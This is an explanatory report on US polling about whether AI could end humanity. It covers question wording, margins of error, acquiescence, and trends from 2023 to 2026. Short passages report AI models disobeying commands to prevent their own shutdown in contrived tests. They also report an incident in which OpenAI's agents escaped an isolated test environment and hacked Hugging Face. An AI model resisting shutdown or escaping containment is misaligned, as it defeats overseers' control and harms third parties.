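# Public opinion on the risk from artificial general intelligence, and why online forums often dismiss it

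## What is the risk that people are asked about, and how is opinion on it measured?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some researchers who build AI and some people who run AI companies think that such systems or their successors could end human life, and pollsters have regularly asked the public about this risk since 2023. Many people say they are worried when asked about it, but few have ranked it among their main concerns. People online often joke about the subject or scorn it, though it takes some care to work out whether their views are typical. Most of the evidence comes from the United States.

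AGI has no single agreed definition. Some people use the term for a system that matches humans in every intellectual task, others for one that matches them in most. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, which for the philosopher Nick Bostrom includes scientific creativity, planning and social skills. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. People could survive such a collapse, for instance under a worldwide dictatorship that AI surveillance makes impossible to overthrow. Pollsters usually ask only about extinction. They also tend to ask about "AI" without specifying what kind, so one person may answer with a hypothetical superintelligence in mind and another with the chatbot on their phone.

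Humans control the fate of other species because of their intelligence rather than their strength or speed. The argument for the risk is that a more intelligent AI system would have the same kind of advantage over humans. The outcome would then depend on whether the system had the right goals. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI system goals reliably (researchers call this the alignment problem), and almost any goal gives a system some reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off, because it would achieve less otherwise. A system with slightly wrong goals might therefore resist correction without any malice. People might also have little time to correct it. The mathematician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that did it better than people could design an even better machine, and so on. He called this an "intelligence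 explosion".

The main sceptical answer is that this story assumes a motive without justifying it. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that a superintelligent machine would have no drive to preserve itself unless its designers built one in. People who take the risk seriously reply that the drive could arise without anyone building it in on purpose. In June 2025 Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, published tests in which AI models sometimes disobeyed direct commands in order to prevent their own shutdown. The scenarios were contrived, and the two sides dispute how much the results show. In 2023 some sceptical researchers dismissed the danger as science fiction because they were confident that AGI was a long way off. Critics of the industry add that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does.

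All of that concerns loss of control, where an AI system does harm that the people running it never wanted. In misuse, a person wants the harm and AI helps, say by showing a terrorist how to make a virus more contagious and more deadly. The two risks need different remedies, since keeping a model away from criminals does nothing to stop it from escaping its own engineers' control. Polls often mix the two, and someone who tells a pollster that AI might end the human race could have either in mind. The Quinnipiac University Poll, in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked Americans whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) doing the harm, and 52% chose the humans against 33% for the agents. But the same poll's question about AI as a threat to human survival didn't separate the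 two risks, so the answers don't measure fear of losing control of AI alone.

### Four kinds of question

Many headline figures come from questions about prompted concern, in which the pollster names a danger and people report how much it worries them. From March 31 to April 2, YouGov (2026) asked Americans how concerned they were, if at all, about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". They could answer very, somewhat, not very or not at all concerned, or not sure. YouGov had put almost the same question to 20,810 adults in 2023, so the results can be compared over time. The answers are ambiguous, though, because "concerned" can mean that a person thinks the event is likely, or that they think it would be terrible, however unlikely it is.

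Questions about estimated likelihood measure only how probable people think an outcome is. In the same 2026 survey, YouGov asked how likely it was that AI would "eventually become more intelligent than people". The options ranged from "very likely" to "not likely at all", with an extra one for people who think it already is. This question is about what AI will be able to do, and someone could think that outcome certain and also harmless.

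In September 2026, the research firm Public First ran a poll about human extinction for Politico, a political news outlet, and had people choose from phrases describing the risk. The Blaze, in *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), listed three of the options: AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, it poses a significant risk of doing so, or it poses a moderate risk. "Moderate" has no fixed size, so one person may use it for a chance of one in a hundred and another for one in four. The result also depends on which answers a journalist adds together. The majority in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), an agency report on the same poll, includes the people who chose "moderate", and the two more serious answers don't add up to a majority without them.

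An open question gives respondents no list of answers to choose from. For example, a pollster asks what could cause human extinction and records the replies, and the share of people who name AI is the measure of unprompted awareness. The best-known open question in American polling is broader. For decades, Gallup has asked people to name the most important problem facing the country. Because open questions like these do not mention AI, the replies are a better guide to what is already on people's minds. The share who mention any one subject is usually far below the share who call it worrying when a pollster brings it up. People who do not mention AI may not have thought of it that day, so a low figure does not show that they have considered the danger and rejected it.

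Ranking questions require people to choose between risks. In August of the year before, YouGov (2025) asked which things were "the most likely to cause human extinction" and let people select up to three from a list. The list included "robots / artificial intelligence", nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid. It also included a zombie apocalypse and an alien invasion, which may have led some respondents to take the question less seriously.

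That question ranks causes of extinction against each other. It cannot measure issue priority, which is how high people rank a subject among the problems they want dealt with or vote on, because someone may think AI is the most likely cause of extinction and still vote on the price of food. To measure issue priority, a pollster has to compare AI with ordinary political subjects. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument in which 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct and 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. The same people answered both questions in the same week, so differences between samples cannot explain the gap. "Don't care" is Jain's interpretation, and a strong one, because a voter with three serious worries could list only two.

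### Who answers, and how far to trust the number

In a probability sample, the pollster draws respondents at random from the population, so everyone has a known chance of selection. For a poll on AI, Fox News started from a national file of registered voters and reached 751 people by telephone and 250 through a text message with a link to the survey. Online polls can also use probability samples. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a probability-based panel, for which the organisers recruit members by random draw and then interview them online.

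Both YouGov surveys used an opt-in panel, whose members volunteer, often for small rewards. The method is cheap and lets pollsters get a survey out within days of an event. But volunteers may differ from everybody else in ways that are relevant to the subject. People who sign up to answer surveys online could well be more comfortable with AI than people who never would, and no statistical formula can measure the difference.

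Pollsters try to correct such differences by weighting responses. If young men make up a smaller share of the sample than of the country, each young man who answered counts as more than one person. YouGov weighted its 2026 survey by gender, age, race, education, region, voter registration, party identification and past votes. The weights ran from about 0.05 to about 5, so some respondents' answers counted roughly a hundred times as much as others'. For *AI Toplines* (2026), AIPI, a policy group that advocates AI regulation, also weighted people by whether they had passed attention checks, which are questions that catch respondents who click through without reading. Weighting can correct the balance of any trait the pollster has measured, but it doesn't directly correct for unmeasured traits, such as a taste for science fiction.

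The margin of error covers one source of inaccuracy, the luck of the draw. For a share p in a random sample of n people, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

If 50% of 1,000 people say yes, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000) = 0.031, or about 3 percentage points either way, so the true share probably lies between 47% and 53%. Here "probably" means that if the pollster drew many fresh samples, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true share. Because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, halving it takes four times as many people.

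Weighting widens the margin of error because a sample in which some people count far more than others is only as precise as a smaller unweighted one. Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the design effect, the factor by which the variance grows. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported a design effect of 1.68 for its survey of 1,330 adults. The plain formula gives a margin of 2.7 points, and multiplying that by the square root of 1.68 gives the 3.5 points that the center published. The table compares the plain formula's margin with the published margin for four surveys.

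| Survey | Respondents | Plain formula | Published margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 adults, probability-based panel | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens, opt-in panel | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters, web panels | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults, text messages and panel | 2.2 | 2.2 |

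The last row comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm Bryson Gillette conducted the survey, which appears on the site of a group campaigning for a ban on superintelligence. Like the other pollsters, the firm weighted its sample, but it calculated its margin of error with the plain formula, which ignores weighting. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat larger than the reported 2.2 points. The table also combines surveys of different populations (adults, adult citizens and likely voters).

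A change between two polls has to be larger than either poll's margin of error before it means much. With 1,000 people in each poll and no weighting, the margin on the difference is about 4.4 points. Margins are also wider for subgroups, because they contain fewer people. The 2026 YouGov sample had 209 people aged 65 or over, which gives a margin of nearly 7 points before allowing for weighting.

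The margin of error covers only chance differences between the sample and the population. For an opt-in panel, it also assumes that weighting has made the volunteers resemble a random sample. YouGov's 2023 poll of 20,810 people has a margin of 0.7 points by the plain formula, but a larger sample does not remove bias in who joins the panel. Fox News warned in its method note that question wording and order can also influence results, and no margin of error includes those effects.

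### The events behind the later polls

The date of a poll matters because the news has changed a lot between surveys, sometimes within weeks. The second wave of the Annenberg survey, reported in August in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ran from June 16 to July 19. It closed just before OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, admitted its part in that month's hacking incident, so it doesn't capture public reaction to the admission. Four moments come up repeatedly in the polling.

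- November 2022: OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a chatbot that answered questions much as a person might. The Straits Times, in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster*, a Reuters report on a Reuters/Ipsos poll, dated AI's arrival on the American national stage from this launch.
- May 30, 2023: The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of experts and public figures signed it, among them the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics objected that companies gain when the public thinks their products more powerful than they are.
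- July 2026: Hugging Face, an AI company, disclosed that it had suffered a hack. Later in the month OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents were responsible. They had got out of an isolated test environment and onto the internet, and OpenAI had realised what they were doing only after the fact.
- September 2026: The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher who stayed at the company, put the chance of that at more than 10% within ten years, though he called the risk from existing models low. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued publicly for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. Public First was interviewing people for Politico between September 13 and 15, while these warnings were in the headlines. The Reuters/Ipsos poll closed on September 20, and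 Quinnipiac published its results on September 30.

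## How many people think AI could end humanity, and why do polls disagree?

Between 17% and 73% of Americans thought in September 2026 that AI might end humanity, depending on the poll and which answers you count. The 73% comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll, in which 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

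The 17% in Public First's poll for Politico chose "almost certain", the most pessimistic answer on offer. The Express Tribune reported that another 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, for a total of 63%. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported that 22% thought the risk very small or non-existent. The remaining 15% or so presumably didn't know.

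These two polls are compatible. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand can still be somewhat concerned, given what would be lost. That person would count towards Quinnipiac's 73% but would probably have told Public First that the risk was very small.

The meaning of poll results can also change when journalists paraphrase them. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quoted Politico's summary that 63% of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day". Taken literally, 63% is too low for that claim, because a person who sees a very small risk also thinks AI could do it. Accounts of the most pessimistic answer differ too. The Blaze reported that 17% believe AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, while Landymore reported that they are almost certain it could. Those beliefs are very different, since most homeowners are almost certain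 that their house could burn down but hardly any expect it to. The option sat at the top of a scale that ran down through "significant" and "moderate", so most respondents probably took it as the highest level of risk, but some may only have meant that the danger is real.

According to a third September survey, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worry that people will use the models to harm others. YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults between September 16 and 18. Quinnipiac also found that misuse worries people more than autonomous AI does. The CBS survey doesn't measure fear of extinction, though, because "harm" can mean anything from financial loss to mass killing. The majority who worry about harm could include many people who have never worried about human extinction.

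### From possible to nearly certain

Ranking the answers by how much a person has to believe to give them removes much of the disagreement between polls. The table starts with the least demanding answer. The order in the middle is partly a matter of judgement, because "concerned", "moderate risk" and "somewhat likely" have no common scale.

| Answer counted | Poll | Respondents | Date | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
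| AI could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race | AIPI | Voters | 2023 | 76% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults | Published September 30, 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Public First for Politico, as reported by The Express Tribune | 2,064 adults | September 13–15, 2026 | 63% |
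| Very or somewhat concerned that AI might bring the human race to an end | YouGov, two surveys | 20,810 adults; 1,000 adult citizens | April 2023 | 46% in both |
| At least somewhat likely that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 1,000 adult citizens | April 7–11, 2023 | 44% |
| Significant risk, or almost certain | Public First for Politico, as reported by The Express Tribune | 2,064 adults | September 13–15, 2026 | 37% |
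| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | The Argument, as reported by Jain | 3,008 registered voters | May 29–June 3, 2026 | 27% |
| Almost certain | Public First for Politico, as reported by The Express Tribune | 2,064 adults | September 13–15, 2026 | 17% |

People could agree with AIPI's statement even if they thought disaster was very unlikely and centuries away, because a real threat may never materialise and "eventually" sets no deadline. About three quarters of voters agreed. Three years later, Quinnipiac found nearly the same share when it asked whether people were concerned about something that "could potentially threaten" survival. When the outcome is described this loosely, asking about concern as well as possibility seems to reduce agreement very little.

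The share falls much further when polls ask about AI ending the human race. YouGov and Quinnipiac both counted everyone who was very or somewhat concerned, yet YouGov's total in 2023 was 27 points lower. Some of the gap may be a real change in opinion, since the surveys were three years apart, but the wording probably accounts for some of it too. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned in 2026 about AI causing the end of humanity. Even the liberals were 12 points below Quinnipiac's figure for all adults that September.

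In April 2023, nearly as many people told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to end the human race (44%) as were concerned about that outcome (46%), even though people can be concerned about something without thinking it likely. In The Argument's 2026 poll, only 27% called extinction from AI likely. A 17-point fall in three years would be surprising, and differences between the questions are a simpler explanation. YouGov's 44% includes people who answered only "somewhat likely", and its respondents had just estimated when humanity would end and were considering AI in a list with nuclear weapons and world war. The Argument also interviewed registered voters, whereas YouGov interviewed adult citizens.

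Only a minority are nearly certain, but 17% is still a startling share of a country to hold that view. If the sample were a simple random one, a poll of this size would put the true figure within about two points of that. Whether these people act differently because of their belief is a separate question.

The September polls are the easiest to compare because they came so close together. Quinnipiac found 38% very concerned, and Public First found 37% who thought the risk significant or the outcome almost certain. The questions differed, and the people may differ too, but in both polls a little over a third of adults gave the more serious answers. Each poll's headline figure also includes people who gave milder answers, with 35% somewhat concerned in Quinnipiac's and 26% seeing a moderate risk in Public First's. These people are the most likely to move in or out of the headline figure when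 a pollster changes a few words.

### What YouGov found when it changed its own questions

In its first survey in April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 people how concerned they were about AI ending the human race. Before that, it asked them how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence and whether they supported a pause in some AI development. The pause question mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", so respondents had just read a warning when they reached the question about extinction. They also had no way to answer that this was impossible. People on social media and in the press later gave YouGov feedback on how it had asked the questions.

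YouGov ran a second survey the same month to deal with this. It dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence and moved the one about a pause to after the one about extinction. It first asked how likely humanity was to end, for any reason, in the next 10, 100, 1,000 or one million years. Then it listed nine possible causes, including AI, and asked how likely each was. It asked about concern only if people had not called that cause impossible, as 10% did for AI. The share who were concerned was again 46%, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, compared with 19% and 27% in the first survey. Conjointly, another research company, asked the same question and got similar results.

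This is good evidence that the first survey's lead-in did not create the worry. But YouGov changed several things at once, and their effects could have offset each other. Removing the mention of profound risks might have calmed people, while several questions in a row about the end of the human race might have alarmed them. The matching results therefore show only that the order and setting of the question made little net difference. Because YouGov kept the central phrase and the same scale of concern, the results don't show how people would have responded to a milder verb or a vaguer outcome.

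Another objection is that "concerned" mixes how likely an event is with how bad it would be, and the second survey still used the word. If some respondents said "very concerned" only to mean that human extinction would be terrible, YouGov's figure overstates how many people expect it.

The second survey allows a partial check, because YouGov asked about both likelihood and concern. Extinction is equally bad whatever causes it, so if people were mainly reporting how bad the outcome would be, concern should be much higher than likelihood for every cause.

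| Possible cause of extinction | At least somewhat likely | Very or somewhat concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | 70% | 66% |
| World war | 67% | 66% |
| An act of God | 62% | 42% |
| AI | 44% | 46% |
| An alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

*Source: YouGov, April 2023.*

For AI, the share of people who were concerned and the share who thought the outcome likely were within the margin of error of each other. For an act of God, many more people thought the outcome likely than were concerned about it. So the objection is right that "concerned" does not tell us what probability a person has in mind, but the word does not seem to have inflated the AI figure by much. This check is imperfect, because "somewhat likely" is also vague and people can choose it to signal alarm too.

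A quarter of respondents said that an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 10% were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes on the list. Some people seem willing to express concern about any catastrophe that a pollster names. But subtracting the 25% for aliens from the 46% for AI wouldn't measure real worry about AI, because someone who worries about aliens may also have sensible fears about AI.

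Naming a cause also seems to raise concern by itself. Early in the survey, before it had mentioned any particular cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the possible end of the human race in general, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. That is lower than the 46% for AI and far lower than the 66% for nuclear weapons. The order makes no sense as a matter of logic. Every way for AI to end humanity is also a way for humanity to end, so

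P(humanity ends because of AI) ≤ P(humanity ends),

and anybody worried about the first has reason to worry about the second. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific, detailed event more probable than a general one that includes it. The fallacy is strictly about probabilities and these were answers about concern, but the likely reason is the same. "Nuclear weapons" brings a picture to mind and "the end of the human race" brings much less of one.

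In a separate survey, YouGov asked about "a technology" without naming AI, and 41% were concerned that one would cause the end of the human race, while 45% were not. Since "a technology" could mean AI, nuclear weapons or an engineered virus, concern about it should be at least as high as concern about any one of them. Yet people were more concerned when the technology was named. Naming AI seems to raise concern modestly, by perhaps three to five points, while naming nuclear weapons raised it by more than 20.

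In 2023, YouGov tested the effect of wording by randomly assigning 1,000 respondents to one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. The first asked only whether people would support or oppose a pause. The second also said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one in a letter, and mentioned their fears. The third added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research. Support was 57%, 61% and 60% respectively, and opposition was 22%, 19% and 20%.

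YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, at least for the versions it tried. That is fair, but with about 333 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is more than 7 points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The first survey used the second version word for word and found 69% in support, eight points more than the second survey found. That gap was larger than the differences between wordings within the second survey. The first survey came soon after the technology leaders published their letter, and it asked its questions in a different order.

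A bigger change in wording can change the proposal itself. Around the same time, Ipsos asked whether the government should temporarily ban the use of AI systems in the United States until people understood them better, and 44% were in favour. A ban on use would have taken away tools people already had, while a pause in development would only have delayed new ones. Someone could reasonably support one policy and oppose the other, so the gap between 44% and 69% is only partly an effect of wording.

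### Agreement with the Statement on AI Risk

In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk and 26% disagreed. When AIPI asked voters about almost the same sentence, 70% agreed.

The way each survey treated undecided people could explain the entire gap. Rethink Priorities let respondents say that they neither agreed nor disagreed, or that they didn't know, and about 15% ended up in the middle. If a pollster pushed those people to choose and they split in the same proportion as everyone else, agreement would be

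59 / (59 + 26) = 69%,

which is almost exactly AIPI's figure. Other things could contribute. AIPI was reporting on voters, who differ from the adult population in age and education. The 70% also comes from a poll in which 86% said that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, and if that question came earlier, it may have put people in a mood to agree. AIPI campaigns for regulation, which is a reason to look closely at its questions, but its result doesn't need bias to explain it.

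Both surveys share a more basic weakness, which is that people tend to agree with whatever statement is put to them. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. Some people want to be polite, and some are in a hurry. Suppose that 20% of people agree with anything and the other 80% divide evenly. Then 60% will agree with a statement, and 60% will agree with its opposite. A pollster can detect this by giving half the sample the statement and the other half its reverse. If the two shares of agreement add up to much more than 100%, the excess is acquiescence. A pollster who tests only one of the two statements can't measure the effect.

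Android Central (2025) reported on a later poll, which YouGov ran for Yahoo that October, under a headline saying most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. In the same poll, 61% called it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". If more than half also predicted that AI would destroy humanity, at least a tenth of respondents must have given both answers. Those answers could be consistent, because a terrorist might do terrible things with an AI less intelligent than its user. But the usual argument for extinction assumes machines more intelligent than people, so it seems more likely that some respondents were agreeing with each prediction as it came along.

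The Statement on AI Risk is about what the world should prioritize, so agreeing with it is not a forecast. A person can sincerely agree with it as a precaution while thinking the danger remote, or disagree with it and still be worried. Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers to the statement, and 31% disagreed with it. Of those, 36% wrote that other problems were more important, many of them objecting to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war or bringing up climate change. Only 23% said AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet.

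Other reasons were much rarer. About 9% of those who disagreed thought that AI would remain under human control, and the same share mentioned its benefits. Another 5% thought AI incapable of doing the harm, often because it has no feelings, and 3% called the fear science fiction. Some answers fell under more than one heading. The people who flatly denied that AI would cause extinction made up about 7% of everyone surveyed (23% of 31%), not far from the 10% who told YouGov that it was impossible. The comparison is rough because people often give the first reason that occurs to them, and a respondent who wrote only about climate change may also have thought the idea ridiculous. The explanations may also be rationalisations of an earlier reaction. Still, they show that people can disagree with the statement without dismissing the danger.

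### Do people have an opinion to report?

In 1947 the market researcher Sam Gill reported in the trade magazine *Tide* that he had asked Americans about the Metallic Metals Act, a law he had invented. About 70% chose one of the four opinions he offered: that it would be a good move for the United States, that it should be left to individual states, that it was all right for foreign countries but not at home, or that it was of no value at all. His result became the classic example of a pseudo-opinion, an answer people make up on the spot because someone asked.

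Gill's evidence is thin, because his article gave no sample size and did not explain how hard the interviewers pressed for a reply. The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser looked for documentation in 1981, found none, and concluded that the story was an anecdote and not a proper study. Their own research found that pseudo-opinions were a real source of error but less common than Gill's 70%. Researchers at the University of Cincinnati later found that 20% to 40% of Americans would give an opinion on an invented subject, partly because they felt social pressure to answer and partly because they guessed from the wording what the interviewer wanted to hear.

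Some of the people in the AI polls were surely doing the same. In April 2023 many Americans had known about ChatGPT for a few months at most, and few had likely thought about whether AI would end the human race before YouGov asked. Such an answer may be honest but have no influence on how the person votes or what they talk about. It might also change if a friend or a favourite politician took a strong view the next day.

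The comparison with Gill's invented law is limited because AI is real, and by September 2026 warnings about it had been on the front pages for days. YouGov also let respondents say they were unsure, as 19% did about whether humanity would end within a millennium and 16% about whether it would end within a decade. Gill's respondents chose from four opinions and, as far as anyone knows, had no "unsure" option.

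In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The frequent users were not simply more anxious in general, since the two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%). Frequent users may differ from non-users in other ways, especially in age, and using a chatbot does not make anyone an expert. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the worry comes from people who have no idea what AI is. In YouGov's separate survey on technology in general, people who had ever worked in the technology industry were about as concerned as everyone else (43% and 41%), but they were also more likely to say that they were not concerned.

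Pseudo-opinions are therefore a good reason to distrust small differences in the AI figures, and to treat "somewhat concerned" as a weak commitment. They explain less well why the share falls so regularly, from about three quarters to less than a fifth, as the answers become more demanding. People who choose at random or agree with everything don't produce that pattern. Most respondents seem to be reading the words and distinguishing a possible disaster from a probable one.

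Agreement between pollsters helps too, but it would help more if the polls were fully independent. YouGov carried out four of them: the two surveys of April 2023, the CBS News poll and the Yahoo poll. If the volunteers on its panel are unusual, all four would share the same bias. This risk is greatest for subjects connected with life online. In 2022 Patrick Sturgis and Jouni Kuha reported that YouGov's estimate of problem gambling in Britain was far higher than estimates from random-sample surveys that could also reach people without internet access, presumably because the people at risk prefer to gamble online. YouGov's polls could be wrong about fear of AI for a similar reason, although it isn't obvious whether their estimates would be too high or too low.

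Quinnipiac, Public First and AIPI also found majorities who see some danger, so the result is unlikely to come from one odd panel or one unlucky sample. Their agreement can't rule out an error that every pollster makes, however. All of them named AI as a possible cause of catastrophe before asking about it, and most offered mild answers that were easy to choose. If naming the danger raises concern by a few points, it does so in every poll.

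The same caution applies to figures for people who aren't worried. Quinnipiac found 25% who were not so concerned or not concerned at all, Public First 22% who saw a very small risk or none, and Rethink Priorities 26% who disagreed with the Statement on AI Risk. In the Politico poll, 26% told Public First that AI leaders who warn of extinction are marketing their products, while about half thought the leaders believe what they say. The share who seem to dismiss the danger depends on the question, and 45% were unconcerned when YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race. Rethink Priorities' follow-up also found that many people who disagree with the statement do so because they have other priorities, not because they have no fear. Acquiescence, on the other hand, makes polls undercount people who dismiss the risk, because those who go along with whatever a pollster puts to them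 are counted as worried, including some who would laugh at the idea in private.

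## Has the worry grown since 2023?

In April 2026, 45% of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race, almost the same share as in April 2023 (46%), though concern had dropped in between. But far more people now name AI as a risk without being prompted. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to make the public more aware of such risks, asks people to list events that could cause human extinction. In April 2023, 12% named AI, and in August 2026, 34% did.

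Measuring a trend requires asking the same question at least twice. Four pollsters asked about AI's effect on society or the country in 2026, but they didn't all ask the same question. In the spring, YouGov found that 46% expected negative effects, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center found 39.5% in June and July. In September, 39% told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact. In October, ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos found that 57% called AI bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Treating these results as a trend would suggest, without good evidence, that Americans warmed to AI over the summer and then turned sharply against it within a few weeks.

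Most of those ups and downs come from differences in the questions. Nearly everyone in the October poll called AI either good or bad (42% and 57%), whereas half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or gave no answer. Annenberg asked about the next ten years, and Reuters/Ipsos asked about the present. In the most quoted result of the autumn, 73% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were concerned about a threat to human survival, but a single reading can't show a trend either.

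Most surveys of opinion on AI cover a single point in time, according to Our World in Data, a research publication. It lists two recurring YouGov surveys among the few sources that allow comparisons over time. One measures how worried workers are about automation of their jobs, and the other measures whether people think robots will ever surpass human intelligence, so neither tracks worry about extinction.

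Pollsters were asking about extreme outcomes before ChatGPT existed. Monmouth University asked Americans in 2015 and again in January 2023 whether they worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, and the worried share rose from under half to a little over half. In 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans, and about one in eight expected machines that outperform people at most work to have an extremely bad effect, possibly human extinction. More than eight in ten also agreed that AI needs careful management. *Preliminary survey results* (Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, 2023), which Zhang and Dafoe co-wrote, reported that this agreement was increasing. That isn't quite the same as growing worry, since most people would also want careful management of aircraft and medicines.

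### YouGov's question on the end of the human race

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans since April 2023 how concerned they are about AI ending the human race. The table gives the share who were very or somewhat concerned in each survey. The 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. It is probably YouGov's too, because the wording matches and YouGov has a result for another AI question from the same time.

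| Date | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 3, 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| April 7–11, 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| March 5–7, 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 37% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |

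Concern fell by 9 points between April 2023 and March 2025, which exceeds the margin of error of about 4 points for the difference between the two polls. That margin is the square root of the sum of the polls' squared margins. The recovery also exceeds sampling error, though no single step proves it. YouGov (2025) reported that concern rose from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025, only just more than the margin of about 5.7 points. The 8-point rise from March 2025 to April 2026 exceeds its margin more comfortably.

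Whether concern has grown depends on the starting point. Concern about AI ending humanity grew by about a fifth between March 2025 and April 2026, but hardly changed between April 2023 and April 2026. The 2023 starting level may have been high partly because YouGov ran its first survey shortly after the technology leaders' letter calling for a pause. By November 2023, when YouGov asked the question again for *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), the letter was no longer news. People may have calmed down as chatbots became ordinary and nothing terrible happened, but no pollster seems to have tested this.

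The share who were very concerned was also stable, at between 16% and 19% in the five surveys with totals of 43% or more. The share who were unsure rose from 13% in April 2023 to 18% in April 2026, but this didn't hide much of a rise in concern among those with an opinion. Leaving out the unsure, 53% were concerned in 2023 and 54% in 2026.

These readings aren't perfectly comparable because different questions came before this one. In the first survey it followed only two questions, while in April 2026 it followed a long list about AI, including several on deepfakes, weapons and consciousness. The difference probably matters less than one might expect, since YouGov's two results in April 2023 matched despite their different settings. The table leaves out YouGov's question about "a technology" ending the human race because it didn't name AI.

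YouGov returned to the subject in September 2026, after the summer's incidents, and reported that concern had risen far above its 2023 level among liberals but had barely moved among conservatives. These figures leave out moderates, so they don't add up to a national share.

### Naming AI without a prompt

Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has asked people to name the three events they think could cause human extinction in the next century, starting with the most probable. It counts people as aware if their answers include AI or something similar. "Robots" and "computers" count, but "technology" doesn't. Each survey had 300 respondents, all adults living in the United States and fluent in English. The Observatory recruited them through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay.

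| Date | Named AI | Margin of error | Rise since the previous survey, in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2022 | 7% | 2.9 points | |
| April 2023 | 12% | 3.7 points | 2.1 |
| April 2024 | 15% | 4.0 points | 1.1 |
| December 2025 | 24% | 4.8 points | 2.8 |
| August 2026 | 34% | 5.4 points | 2.7 |

The last two columns are calculations from the plain formula for a random sample. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For the latest rise, from 24% to 34%, it is

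√(0.24 × 0.76 / 300 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 300) = 0.037,

or 3.7 points, so the 10-point rise is about 2.7 standard errors. If the true share had not changed, a difference at least that large would turn up by luck about once in 150 pairs of surveys. The size of the rise is much less certain than its existence, because the 95% range runs from about 3 points to about 17. By contrast, the increase between April 2023 and April 2024 could easily be chance.

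The Existential Risk Observatory also suggested, more tentatively, that awareness was growing faster than in the previous two years, perhaps as fast as after ChatGPT's launch. In its figures, awareness rose about 1.25 points a month both recently and after the launch, but less than half a point a month between April 2024 and December 2025. The difference between the recent rate and the slower one is only about 1.4 standard errors, so awareness may have sped up in 2026, or it may have been climbing steadily since 2024.

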